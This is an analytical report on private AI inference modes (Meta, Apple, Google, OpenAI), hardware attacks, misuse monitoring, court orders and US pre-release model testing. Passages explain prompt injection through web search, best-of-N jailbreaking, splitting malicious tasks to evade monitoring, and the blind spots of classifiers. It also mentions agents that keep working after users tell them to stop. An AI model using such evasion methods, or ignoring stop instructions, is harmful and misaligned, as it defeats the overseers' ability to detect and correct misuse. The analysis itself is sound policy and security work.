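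WhatsApp uses its copy of AMD's root key to verify that a real AMD chip signed the report. The random number shows that nobody has replayed an old report. Because the report also covers the public key, the phone can check that it is talking to the machine the chip measured and not to a server in between that is reusing the report.

A fingerprint identifies software but doesn't show whether the software copies conversations. For that, Meta relies on a *transparency log*, a record that can be added to but should never lose old entries. Before Meta deploys a new version, it sends the fingerprint to Cloudflare, the internet company that keeps the log. Cloudflare adds the time and a serial number and signs the entry. The phone won't connect if this signature is missing or too old, or if the version is on a list of withdrawn software that Meta republishes every three hours. Meta keeps a copy of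 the program for researchers to examine.

The phone sends the question about the car only after checking the isolated machine's attestation. It encrypts the question with a key that only the phone and that machine hold. The machine decrypts the question and may pass it to models on other isolated machines, which check one another's attestations in the same way. The answer returns to the phone encrypted.

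The machine then discards both the question and the answer. It has no database, and Meta has switched off the feature that keeps a model's working memory between requests. The phone must therefore resend the whole conversation with every new question. Meta's staff cannot log in to a machine while it is serving users, and only approved types of log entry can leave it. When the user closes the chat, Meta AI loses the context too, as *The Day the Provider* explains.

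### Whom the user still has to trust

This arrangement replaces one large act of trust in Meta with several smaller ones, some of which still concern Meta.

| Role | In Meta's system | What a dishonest or careless party could do | Main restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | AMD and Nvidia | Vouch for a machine that is not isolated | The company's reputation |
| Author of the server software | Meta | Write a program that leaks conversations | Logged fingerprints and researchers who inspect the program |
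| Keeper of the log | Cloudflare | Sign a version without recording it publicly | Serial numbers that outsiders can check |
| Relay | Fastly | Help Meta work out who sent a request | The question itself stays encrypted |
| Maker of the app | Meta | Copy the question before encrypting it, or skip the checks | Researchers who take the app apart |

Meta treats collusion with its chip suppliers as "out of scope", meaning it has not tried to defend against it. This is reasonable, because anyone building such a system has to trust the hardware at some point. AMD also sells to many other customers and would lose a great deal if it falsely vouched for a machine.

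According to a footnote in Meta's white paper, Cloudflare keeps "a simple log" rather than a Merkle tree, the structure many transparency logs use. In a Merkle tree, each new state of the log depends mathematically on all earlier entries, so outsiders can prove that nobody has removed or altered one. If Cloudflare signed a secret version for Meta and left it out of the public log, phones would accept it. A careful user could notice by switching on WhatsApp's transparency reports, which record the serial number and signature for each session, and comparing them with the public log. But the reports are off by default, so probably very few people do this.

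NCC Group (2025), a security firm that Meta hired to assess the message-summary feature, describes the third parties as playing key roles. They make it harder for Meta to cheat by changing only the server, but they don't protect the user from the app itself. WhatsApp handles the question before encrypting it and the answer after decrypting it, and it also runs the checks that are supposed to guard against Meta. An altered app could send a second copy of either one elsewhere and still produce a transparency report that shows no sign of a problem.

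Meta would risk being caught if it tried this, since researchers regularly reverse-engineer popular apps and millions of people install the same version. But companies often put a feature in an app and switch it on later for selected users, so researchers could examine the app without ever seeing the feature run.

### The services compared

Apple set the pattern in June 2024 with Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The servers use Apple's own chips. Apple publishes the software for every production release and gives researchers tools to run it on a Mac. Because Apple also makes the phone and its operating system, users have fewer companies to trust but depend on Apple for nearly everything.

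Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on isolated hardware for features on Pixel phones, such as summaries of recordings. Google's outside auditors concluded that the system protected users well from rogue employees, but not if Google itself decided to expose their data. That limit matters because a self-binding commitment has to restrain the organisation as well as its employees.

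OpenAI is at an earlier stage. It presented Private Inference in September 2026 and began testing it with a small group of business customers in November, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). The company has not said when it will be generally available. Faisal notes that OpenAI already does not train on these customers' data, whereas it trains on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. The protection is therefore not going first to the people whose conversations are most exposed. OpenAI seems to intend a wider rollout, since its job advertisement *Software Engineer, Private Computing* describes a team working on privacy "even from OpenAI" across ChatGPT and future consumer devices.

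| Service | Stage in December 2026 | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | In use since 2024 | Software for every production release, and some source code |
| Google Private AI Compute | In use since November 2025 | A technical description and an outside audit |
| Meta Private Processing, including Incognito Chat | In use; Incognito Chat announced in May 2026 | Logged fingerprints; programs for "eligible" researchers; no models or system prompts |
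| OpenAI Private Inference | Early test with a few business customers | OpenAI describes the hardware as open to independent verification |
| Meta's fully private agent mode | Promised in August 2026, without a date | Nothing at the time of the promise |
| ChatGPT locked chats, for contrast | In use since October 2026 | Nothing relevant, since OpenAI can still read the chats |

Meta already had Incognito Chat when Zuckerberg promised a fully private mode for personal agents, so his promise was more ambitious. In Meta's essay, he describes an agent that works around the clock and understands everything its user cares about. Such an agent needs a lasting memory, but Private Processing protects people partly by not keeping one.

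Meta could encrypt the stored memory, but an agent that works while its owner is asleep needs to get the key without the owner's phone. The isolated machines would have to keep the key or get it from another protected system, and each new version of the software would also need access to it. Someone who compromised an agent's memory might get years of stored messages, health records and plans at once, whereas someone who compromises today's system can read conversations that pass through it from then on. Meta's success with Incognito Chat is therefore only partial evidence that it can build the agent mode.

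### Attackers with access to the machine

Researchers have repeatedly broken the isolation that these services depend on. In autumn 2025, a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham showed that a device costing about $50, placed between a server's processor and its memory, could defeat the protections of both Intel and AMD chips. Weeks later, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which worked on newer memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. On Intel machines, they extracted the keys that sign attestations, so an attacker could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. On AMD machines, they recovered secret keys from inside an isolated program.

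These attacks require someone to open the server and control its ordinary software. Intel and AMD replied that they do not design these products to withstand such physical attacks. That answer is reasonable for a company that rents space in a cloud provider's building and trusts the provider's guards, but it is a poor one for users of a private mode, because the company that promised it could not read their conversations also owns the building.

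Meta's defence against physical attacks includes encrypted memory, monitoring and "industry standard" security at its data centres. These measures should stop a thief or a single dishonest technician, but they would do much less to stop Meta's management, which controls the guards. Apple has gone further by photographing the components of its servers in high resolution, sealing the machines with switches that detect tampering, and having an outside observer monitor the process. The observer adds a human check to the technical ones, so Apple's supposed inability to read conversations also depends partly on an inspector the company chose.

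Meta also acknowledges that the Nvidia chips running its models do not encrypt their memory or the connections between chips working on the same request. Meta argues that the memory is hard to reach, that the connections are very fast, and that nobody currently sells equipment for intercepting them. The lack of equipment for sale is reassuring about most attackers but less so about Meta, which designs chips itself. Meta is considering newer Nvidia hardware that can encrypt the connections.

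Random routing limits the damage from one compromised machine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insider has tampered with one of 1,000 machines and that each session goes to a machine at random. A person who starts ten sessions has about a 1 per cent chance of reaching the compromised machine. Someone who starts ten a day for a year has about a 97 per cent chance. The insider can't choose a victim and may not know whose words they are reading, but could still collect many conversations, some of which would identify their authors.

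Such an insider would once have had an easier option. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), which reports on a security audit from August 2025, lists at least 18 findings. One was that the attestation was not tied to Meta's own machines, so a genuine AMD chip in an attacker's possession might have passed the check. Another was that nothing guaranteed attestations were fresh. Meta's current white paper describes the random number that solves the freshness problem and includes the identities of authorised machines among the items in its log, so the audit seems to have led to improvements.

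Some attacks don't need physical access. In January 2026, researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center published StackWarp, which lets someone who controls a server's ordinary software interfere with a program inside AMD's isolated memory. AMD released updates to fix it. WhatsApp sets a minimum firmware version, so the phone can refuse to connect to a chip that lacks a necessary fix. AMD also leaves some other attacks out of scope, including certain ones that infer secrets from how a program uses shared parts of the processor, and expects software authors to deal with them.

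Erasing a conversation does not protect it if someone has recorded the encrypted traffic. Trail of Bits warned that an attacker could store that traffic now and decrypt it years later with a quantum computer.

### Software that nobody outside has checked

The log proves that a version exists, but someone still has to read the program to find out what it does. Meta gives programs only to researchers it considers eligible. Trail of Bits found that outsiders could not build the main software images from source code and confirm that their fingerprints matched those on Meta's servers. Without that check, researchers have to work backwards from the finished program, which is slow and makes a well-hidden flaw easier to miss. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) promised source code for certain components, including the one that verifies attestations.

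Meta keeps the models and their system prompts (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's question) entirely private, although their fingerprints are in the log. Meta stresses that the private items contain no executable code, but in an AI service a written instruction can also change what the system does with a conversation. For example, an outsider who had inspected every program could not rule out a system prompt that makes the model give certain users slanted answers. Isolation would then keep the conversation secret from Meta, but Meta would still influence what the model said.

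A harmful version could also be released and expire before any researcher saw the program. Meta releases its basic software image about once a week, and each version expires after some weeks. If a version contains a security fix that a supplier has shared in confidence, Meta may withhold the program from researchers, usually for up to 90 days, in which time about 13 weekly versions could appear. Phones accept a new version as soon as Cloudflare has signed its fingerprint, even if no one has inspected it. The harmful version's fingerprint would remain in the log, though, and Meta would eventually have to produce a matching program or explain why it couldn't.

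Meta aims for any attempt to weaken the protection either to stop the system from receiving data or to become "publicly discoverable". In the second case, Meta can break its promise but is likely to be found out. This commitment is much better than an ordinary privacy policy because a hidden breach leaves evidence in another company's records. How quickly someone notices depends on how many researchers look. Meta could shorten the delay by having phones reject any software version that independent reviewers have not yet approved, but it has probably not done so because that would also slow urgent security fixes.

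Meta can also withdraw a private mode openly. PPC Land notes that Instagram ended support for end-to-end encrypted chats after 8 May 2026, five days before Meta announced Incognito Chat. Making a company technically unable to read conversations protects the ones people have already had, but it does not oblige the company to keep offering the service.

### Information the agent sends elsewhere

Even perfect isolation does not protect the data a machine sends out. When Incognito Chat needs recent information, the model writes a search query. The query leaves the protected machine in plain text and passes through Meta's ordinary systems to a search company. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the query, but a question about a rare illness in a small town may still identify the person.

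Meta limits each search query to 100 characters and each user prompt to five queries, so up to 500 characters can leave with each prompt, enough for a name, an address and a diagnosis. The unpublished system prompt helps determine what the model puts in those queries. Users can see the exact search terms afterwards, which makes systematic abuse risky, and they can turn search off.

Outsiders might also exploit this route through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read. A web page could contain an instruction to put part of the conversation into the model's next search. Meta's white paper states that prompt injection cannot expose any data because features built on Private Processing share none with anyone else. That is hard to reconcile with web search, and the paper's section on searching gives prompt injection as a reason for limiting the number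 of queries.

A personal agent would send far more information outside the private mode. Zuckerberg writes that his agent plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake and orders the ingredients. The shop has to see the order and the delivery address, even if the conversation between Zuckerberg and his agent is encrypted. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes OpenAI's always-on agents, which work across whichever apps the user connects. If an agent reads a private calendar on a protected machine and then writes to an airline, an employer and a doctor, each recipient learns something that the private mode can no longer keep private.

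Meta could truthfully say that it cannot read such an agent's memory even if its other services receive data about much of what the agent does, for instance when it posts on Instagram or messages a business. A precise promise would list the kinds of information that leave the protected area and who receives them. The agent could also ask before sending anything sensitive, but people who have to approve dozens of messages a day will soon approve them without reading them.

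### Why WhatsApp's encryption is an imperfect comparison

Zuckerberg compares the promised mode to WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption. In WhatsApp, the sender's phone encrypts each message, the recipient's phone decrypts it, and the servers in between only deliver it. Even if Meta handed control of those servers to an enemy, the enemy could not read the messages without breaking the encryption or compromising a phone.

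Mathematicians have found ways to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, but these are still far too slow for large language models, so the models have to work on readable text. In a private mode, one of the two "ends" is a computer in Meta's data centre, where the readable text exists while the model processes it. The user depends on hardware to stop Meta from reading that text, and researchers have shown that people with access to the hardware can sometimes bypass this protection.

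End-to-end encryption also requires some trust in outside parties. WhatsApp has to give the sender the recipient's real public key, not an eavesdropper's, and Cloudflare checks the proofs WhatsApp publishes about its key directory. Users can also compare keys in person by scanning a code on each other's phones, which nobody can do with an isolated machine in a data centre. Meta acknowledges in its white paper that Private Processing relies on different technology from end-to-end encryption and requires different guarantees, but its promotional statement that nobody can read Incognito Chat omits this.

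A person who wants the protection of end-to-end encryption, with no readable text on anybody else's computer, has to run an open model on their own computer. Once they have downloaded the weights, they can disconnect from the internet and use the model without relying on attestations or logs. The developer cannot withdraw the copy or quietly update it. The model will usually be weaker, because the most capable ones need far more memory than a phone or an ordinary laptop has. The user still has to trust their operating system and the program that runs the model, and if they reconnect to let the model search the web, the search company will see what it looks for.

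## Misuse monitoring, court orders and police requests under a private mode

A company that cannot read its users' conversations cannot check them for weapons work, cyberattacks or child abuse. Developers rely partly on those checks when they judge a model safe to release. Anthropic, for example, uses classifiers (programs that look for signs of misuse) as part of its protection against biological weapons.

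Under a private mode, the model can still refuse a request, and a filter on the same isolated machine can still block a dangerous answer. But the company can't open the conversation afterwards to investigate. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that people review flagged conversations because automated systems may not fully capture the user's intent. If they find a serious violation, OpenAI closes the user's accounts, and it refers some cases to the police. A private mode rules out this review and the actions that depend on it.

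### Zuckerberg's two requests

In Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg promises a private mode whose contents Meta cannot "see or grant access to". He also writes that labs should help the police identify "bad actors attempting to misuse their systems". He does not explain how Meta would identify someone whose conversations it cannot read.

Meta could keep Incognito Chat private and still help the police if it helped only with people who use its ordinary service. But anyone planning a serious crime has an obvious reason to choose Incognito Chat, which Meta designed so that the company would not know who is asking.

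Zuckerberg's main answer to misuse is to strengthen the defenders. He expects them to have more computing power than attackers, and sometimes better models. His proposal for early government access to models serves the same purpose. For biological and chemical weapons, he would focus on controlling physical materials, which he thinks are easier to regulate than knowledge. These measures don't require anyone to read conversations, so they fit well with a private mode. They might make attacks harder, but they would not help the police find a particular attacker.

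### Misuse spread over many conversations

A filter that examines one message at a time misses some of the most serious misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations. The attackers split the work into small tasks that each looked innocent, and told the model they were doing defensive security testing. Anthropic found the campaign by monitoring use of its service, then banned the accounts and warned the victims.

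Attackers can also use *best-of-N* jailbreaking, which means rewording a blocked request until one version gets through. If a filter wrongly passes one rewording in 100, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 300 versions has about a 95 per cent chance of success. Closing the account after ten attempts reduces the chance to about 10 per cent, but the company can do this only if its system keeps some record of earlier requests.

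Monitoring also covers the models' own behaviour. OpenAI wants to detect agents that carry on after a user tells them to stop, a problem that might show only during a long task. A private mode can therefore hide a model's misbehaviour from the developer that needs to correct it.

Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule for its most capable models in June 2026. The company says that its staff cannot read the stored conversations by default, that only a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and that a tamper-proof log records all access. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an analysis from the training company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years.

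Many businesses declined to use the first of these models, Claude Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, would not expose its private test questions. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if rivals did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and publicly reaffirmed zero retention on 19 August. A day later, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic planned to soften its rule.

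### Classifiers inside the protected hardware

The most private form of monitoring runs entirely on the isolated machine. The machine decrypts the user's question, and a classifier checks it and the model's draft answer. If the classifier detects, say, instructions for making a nerve agent, the machine withholds the answer, sends out only a refusal that no one but the user sees, and then erases everything.

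Users can rephrase a question that the classifier mistakenly refuses. A bigger problem is that the company never learns about these mistakes, or about dangerous answers that the classifier misses. It has to improve the classifier with examples from elsewhere, such as its own tests or conversations outside the private mode. It must also get users' devices to accept the improved version, which could delay an urgent fix.

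If the company publishes its misuse classifier, attackers can practise against it on their own computers, but if the classifier is secret, users can't tell what it detects. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that isolated hardware can support strong safeguards, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges.

A classifier that erases everything also can't detect a pattern over several weeks. No system can do so without retaining some information, as Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). A system might keep only a running count of each account's blocked requests, but that would require linking requests to accounts, which Meta's anonymous credentials are meant to prevent.

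### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's August preview of Private Safety Processing describes a system that examines related interactions together. The conversations stay on infrastructure the customer controls or, in an option still under development at the time, on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. According to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026), the analysis is done by an AI agent that might notice, for instance, that someone has spread the development of a piece of malware over several conversations.

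When the system finds a problem, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate using its own records. OpenAI then decides whether to restrict the account, and may ask the customer for more context. Gogia thinks this arrangement shifts the burden of investigation to the customer rather than removing it.

That burden could be heavy, because serious misuse is rare. Suppose one session in 100,000 involves it, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of those sessions but wrongly flags one innocent session in 1,000. Ten million sessions would then produce 99 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Looking at several sessions together should reduce the share of false alerts, but someone still has to separate them from the correct ones. OpenAI's staff can't do this from a label, so an innocent customer may have to show OpenAI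 its confidential conversations to prove it did nothing wrong.

Appeals matter even when a company can read the evidence. Between January and June 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and reversed about 1,000 bans. Most banned users did not appeal, so these figures do not show how many bans were mistaken.

OpenAI has also kept several ways to read content. Its staff review the images it keeps as possible child sexual abuse material. Its current terms let it make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers if it notifies them in writing beforehand. One alternative, Private Retention, stores their content in encrypted logs on OpenAI-managed infrastructure, with no human review "unless required by applicable law". Another, Safety Retention, lets staff read flagged content if OpenAI considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe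 risks.

These exceptions may be sensible, since OpenAI might otherwise have to choose between ignoring a likely attack and cutting off a customer entirely. They also make the commitment easy to revise, because OpenAI can send a letter replacing its promise not to keep a customer's data with a right to read some of it. The customer would at least know about the change and could stop using the model.

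### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In September, Anthropic announced its own scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets a business store its records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that analyse a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen login details. The systems send alerts directly to the customer, whose own staff handle them, so Anthropic's employees do not have to review anything.

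Banks and law firms have good reasons to prefer that alerts go to their own security teams. Their rules often restrict who may see legal advice or market-sensitive information, and they already employ people cleared to read it. Those employees can also dismiss a false alert without sending anything outside the company. An attacker who has stolen an employee's password would probably not control the security team.

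EFS works less well if the customer is the attacker. A front company would receive the warning about its own weapons programme and could learn from it which requests to disguise. Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing customers carefully, and it offers EFS only to eligible ones. But in its announcement it mentions alerts only to the customer, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would hear about a customer that ignored them.

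| Design | What leaves the protected area | Who learns of a flag | If the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that erases everything | A refusal | The user | The user can rephrase |
| Private Safety Processing | A category and severity level for OpenAI | OpenAI and the customer | The customer can appeal, and may have to share content |
| EFS | Alerts for the customer | The customer's staff | The customer's staff dismiss it |
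| Anthropic's ordinary 30-day retention | Prompts and answers, which Anthropic stores | Anthropic's approved reviewers | Reviewers can read the conversation |

Anthropic planned to make EFS broadly available in the autumn. Until then, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. But Anthropic said in the same announcement that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it was "not sufficient", so it was temporarily accepting a safeguard for these customers that it considered inadequate. They were probably among its least dangerous users, but the decision suggests that commercial pressure can weaken monitoring as well as release criteria. For newer models, including Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *API and data retention* still lists 30-day retention as the rule unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception.

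### What the software looks for

In both business schemes, the AI company's software still has to read the conversations. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* stresses the difference between a promise that employees can't see data and a promise that the company's systems can't. When the companies first described their plans in August, neither had published its criteria for flagging or an independent audit of its design. OpenAI's documentation now refers customers to a technical white paper.

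If an alert has ten possible categories and three levels of severity, it can carry only 30 different labels, and one label reveals very little about a conversation. But whoever writes the categories can choose more revealing ones. A system that looks for malware today could look for leaks to journalists after an update, and the company could still truthfully say that its staff had read nothing.

Apple faced this objection in 2021, when it planned to check iPhone users' photos against a list of known child abuse images before upload. Critics warned that governments would demand additions to the list, and Apple dropped the plan the following year. An AI company could address the objection by publishing its detection categories and letting customers verify which version of the detection software is running. OpenAI may be moving in this direction, since Faisal reports that it is pairing Private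 Safety Processing with Private Inference, its test of isolated hardware.

### A court order against a deletion policy

A promise to delete conversations is a policy that a court can override. In May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had erased themselves. OpenAI normally removed such chats within 30 days. It had to keep saving new ones until late September, although the users were not parties to the case.

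After ordering OpenAI to preserve user chats, the court also compelled it to produce 20 million chats, as *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes. OpenAI had to remove identifying details first, but this protection is imperfect because people often describe themselves in a conversation.

OpenAI said the preservation order did not affect business customers with zero retention because OpenAI had never had their data. This is strong evidence for storing less. The newer monitoring schemes lose part of this advantage, because under EFS a customer keeps 30 days of records that might not otherwise exist, and someone suing the customer could demand them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has addressed whether a litigant could also obtain a customer's logs by suing the AI company. American courts generally ask whether a party has "possession, custody, or control" of the evidence, and customer-held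 keys would help the AI company argue that it has none of these.

### Orders to change the software

An operator with no readable records of conversations may still have other useful information. A court could ask Meta when an account used the private mode, ask the relay company for internet addresses, or ask for search queries that left the protected machine. Together, these records could help identify someone, even though they might not reveal a conversation.

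A court might also order the operator to start recording. In 2007 a federal court in California issued such an order to TorrentSpy, a file-sharing search site that did not log its visitors' requests. The court ruled that data held briefly in a server's working memory counted as stored information, so the site had to preserve it. TorrentSpy cut off American users rather than comply. An AI company could argue that its case is different because it cannot reach the memory of an isolated machine without redesigning the service.

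In 2016, at the US government's request, a court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused and challenged the order. The FBI then got into the phone with outside help and dropped the request, so no higher court decided whether a judge could compel a company to weaken its own product. A British law lets ministers order companies to maintain a means of access to users' data and forbids the companies to disclose the order. After reports of such an order in early 2025, Apple stopped offering its strongest iCloud encryption to new British users.

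Suppose a court ordered Meta to copy one suspect's future conversations. Meta could not easily do this on its servers, because it doesn't know which requests are the suspect's. It could alter the server software to copy everyone's conversations, but the new version's fingerprint would appear in Cloudflare's log, and researchers might eventually find the change. Meta could more easily send the suspect an altered version of WhatsApp that copies each message before encrypting it. A careful design can therefore make mass surveillance detectable while still leaving it possible to target one person. It also protects past conversations better than future ones, because no order can recover text that the machine has really erased.

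A legislature has more options than a court. It could require companies to run a particular classifier in every private mode and report what it detects, or forbid them to offer the most capable models without readable logs. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order even encrypted services to detect child abuse material. US law requires companies to report such material when they learn of it, but does not require them to search for it. An American operator that cannot see images may therefore have nothing to report, but Congress could require it to search. Zuckerberg can't promise that a system Meta is unable to open will remain legal.

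### Privacy or readable logs

Zuckerberg argues for privacy partly because he worries about governments using AI to control people. A personal agent's memory would give a government an exceptionally complete record to seize. Companies can also misuse such records, and hackers can steal them. A rule limiting access to approved reviewers protects users only as long as the company keeps the rule and the law allows it to. People also ask for help more honestly when they don't expect a stranger to read the question, which matters most for those who are ill, frightened or in legal trouble.

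The case for readable logs is strongest when a single user could do enormous harm. Police can investigate an ordinary fraud afterwards through bank records and witnesses, but by the time they investigate a biological attack it may be too late to prevent most of the deaths. Logs add little protection if open models are just as capable as the company's, because an attacker can avoid monitoring by running one privately, but they add more if the company's model is well ahead.

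This suggests making the degree of privacy depend on what the model can do. Anthropic already does a version of this. According to its help pages, eligible customers can still use earlier models without retention, and the 30-day rule is reserved for the more capable ones. But people will want privacy most for the best models, because those can handle more of their lives.

Meta's promised mode makes this difficulty worse, because Zuckerberg wants to give superintelligent agents to billions of people. The existing schemes offer him limited help because they are meant for businesses. OpenAI addressed its preview to enterprise customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, and Anthropic designed EFS for businesses. A bank's security team can receive an alert about an employee, but an alert about a private individual's agent would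 go to the suspect. Meta could send a label to its own staff instead, but it would have to connect the label to an account, and users would reasonably ask what else the system could report.

Meta could at least treat the private mode as a separate release under its safety framework. It would test whether refusals and filters keep the risk acceptable when an attacker can try hundreds of times and nobody can review the attempts or close the account. If a model passed only with monitoring, Meta could offer a less capable one in the private mode.

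## What governments can see of models in development

Governments usually know less about an unreleased model than the developer's staff, directors or invited assessors do, but they can do more with what they learn. They can repair public computer systems, warn hospitals and banks, refuse to buy a model, and sometimes stop its distribution. Their options depend partly on when they first see the model.

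| What officials see | What they can learn | What they can do | US federal position, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a training run | Who is training a model, at what scale and with what security | Prepare tests, check security | No general duty to notify |
| Training checkpoints | Roughly what the model can already do | Start repairing critical systems early | Proposed by Zuckerberg |
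| Finished model before release | Its abilities, and how well its safeguards work | Report flaws, repair systems, ask for changes | Voluntary, for up to 30 days |
| Reports on internal deployment | How the developer uses unreleased models | Ask questions | Largely up to developers |
| Incident reports | What went wrong and who was affected | Help victims, investigate, warn other developers | Task force demands them but has named no penalty |

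### Notice of a training run

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report very large training runs (generally those above 10²⁶ computing operations), how they protected the resulting models, and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would pass that threshold in about 29 days. Officials who receive a notice therefore learn that a capable model may be only weeks or months away, but not what it will be able to do, because two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in skill.

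The European Union uses a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which the same cluster would pass in three days. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has met or will meet the threshold. The Commission's AI Office can also demand access to a model to test it. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice send the office their safety frameworks and a report on each model's risks, normally by the time the model goes on the market. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to the company.

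### Testing by agreement

American officials learn about unreleased models mainly through agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

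Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals do not hide the model's capabilities. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests can run in classified settings. This presumably lets officials compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons or network weaknesses, which no private assessor could do. The centre is also helping develop tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), which uses a newer abbreviation for the centre, reports on a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry.

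Britain's AI Security Institute also gets its access by agreement. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes agreements with the institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, that cover Microsoft's safeguards as well as its models. Access to safeguards can help evaluators find weaknesses that developers can then fix. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. CAISI had also found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take control of a user's session, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

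Neither body can stop a release. OpenAI had a strong incentive to fix a flaw that took a day to repair and would have embarrassed the company. A warning that called for a two-month delay would be a much harder test of these agreements.

### The 2026 executive order

In May 2026 the White House prepared an order that would have required a 90-day review before release. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May because he feared the order would weaken America's lead, according to The Next Web. Twelve days later he signed a version with a voluntary review of up to 30 days.

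The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, the power to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom it and the government choose together. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

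OpenAI said within days that it would take part (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). The government showed companies the detailed framework on 4 August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that it was still unpublished on 10 September. The threshold is also classified, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

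Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has kept its promise to submit covered models, because they do not know which models are covered. Even a developer that skipped the review might not be sure that it had. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Keeping some of the tests secret makes sense, because a published hacking test can help attackers and lets developers train for it. But the government could publish the rules of the process without publishing the test questions.

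The framework also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A developer can therefore avoid the review by publishing a model's weights, though that would make any dangerous ability much harder to contain. The exemption is especially relevant to Meta, which plans to resume open releases. A day after the Axios report, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering whether to extend the framework to open models. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wrote in a post that the United States still lacked a "statutory, predictable process" and that covering only closed models concentrated the uncertainty on a few companies (quoted in TechCentral.ie).

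### Pressure on Meta

In June, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to federal reviews. Officials had been pressing the company by email, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meta replied, "We hope to sign the agreement soon" (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon': White House calls on Meta*).

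The standoff seems to have ended, though there is apparently no public record of a signed agreement between Meta and CAISI. Meta joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others at the White House on 4 August to review the framework, and six days later Zuckerberg published his essay proposing a different arrangement. Publicity may have moved Meta faster than any rule could have, because being the last holdout made its refusal newsworthy. Publicity puts less pressure on a company that has signed and then submits a model late, because nobody outside sees the delay.

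### Export controls on two Anthropic models

The government showed that it could stop a model without a licensing law. On 12 June, ten days after the order disclaimed compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone.

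The US Commerce Department lifted the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The government had not published the letter when lawyers began analysing it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The public therefore could not check whether the risk justified the ban or what Anthropic had to do to end it.

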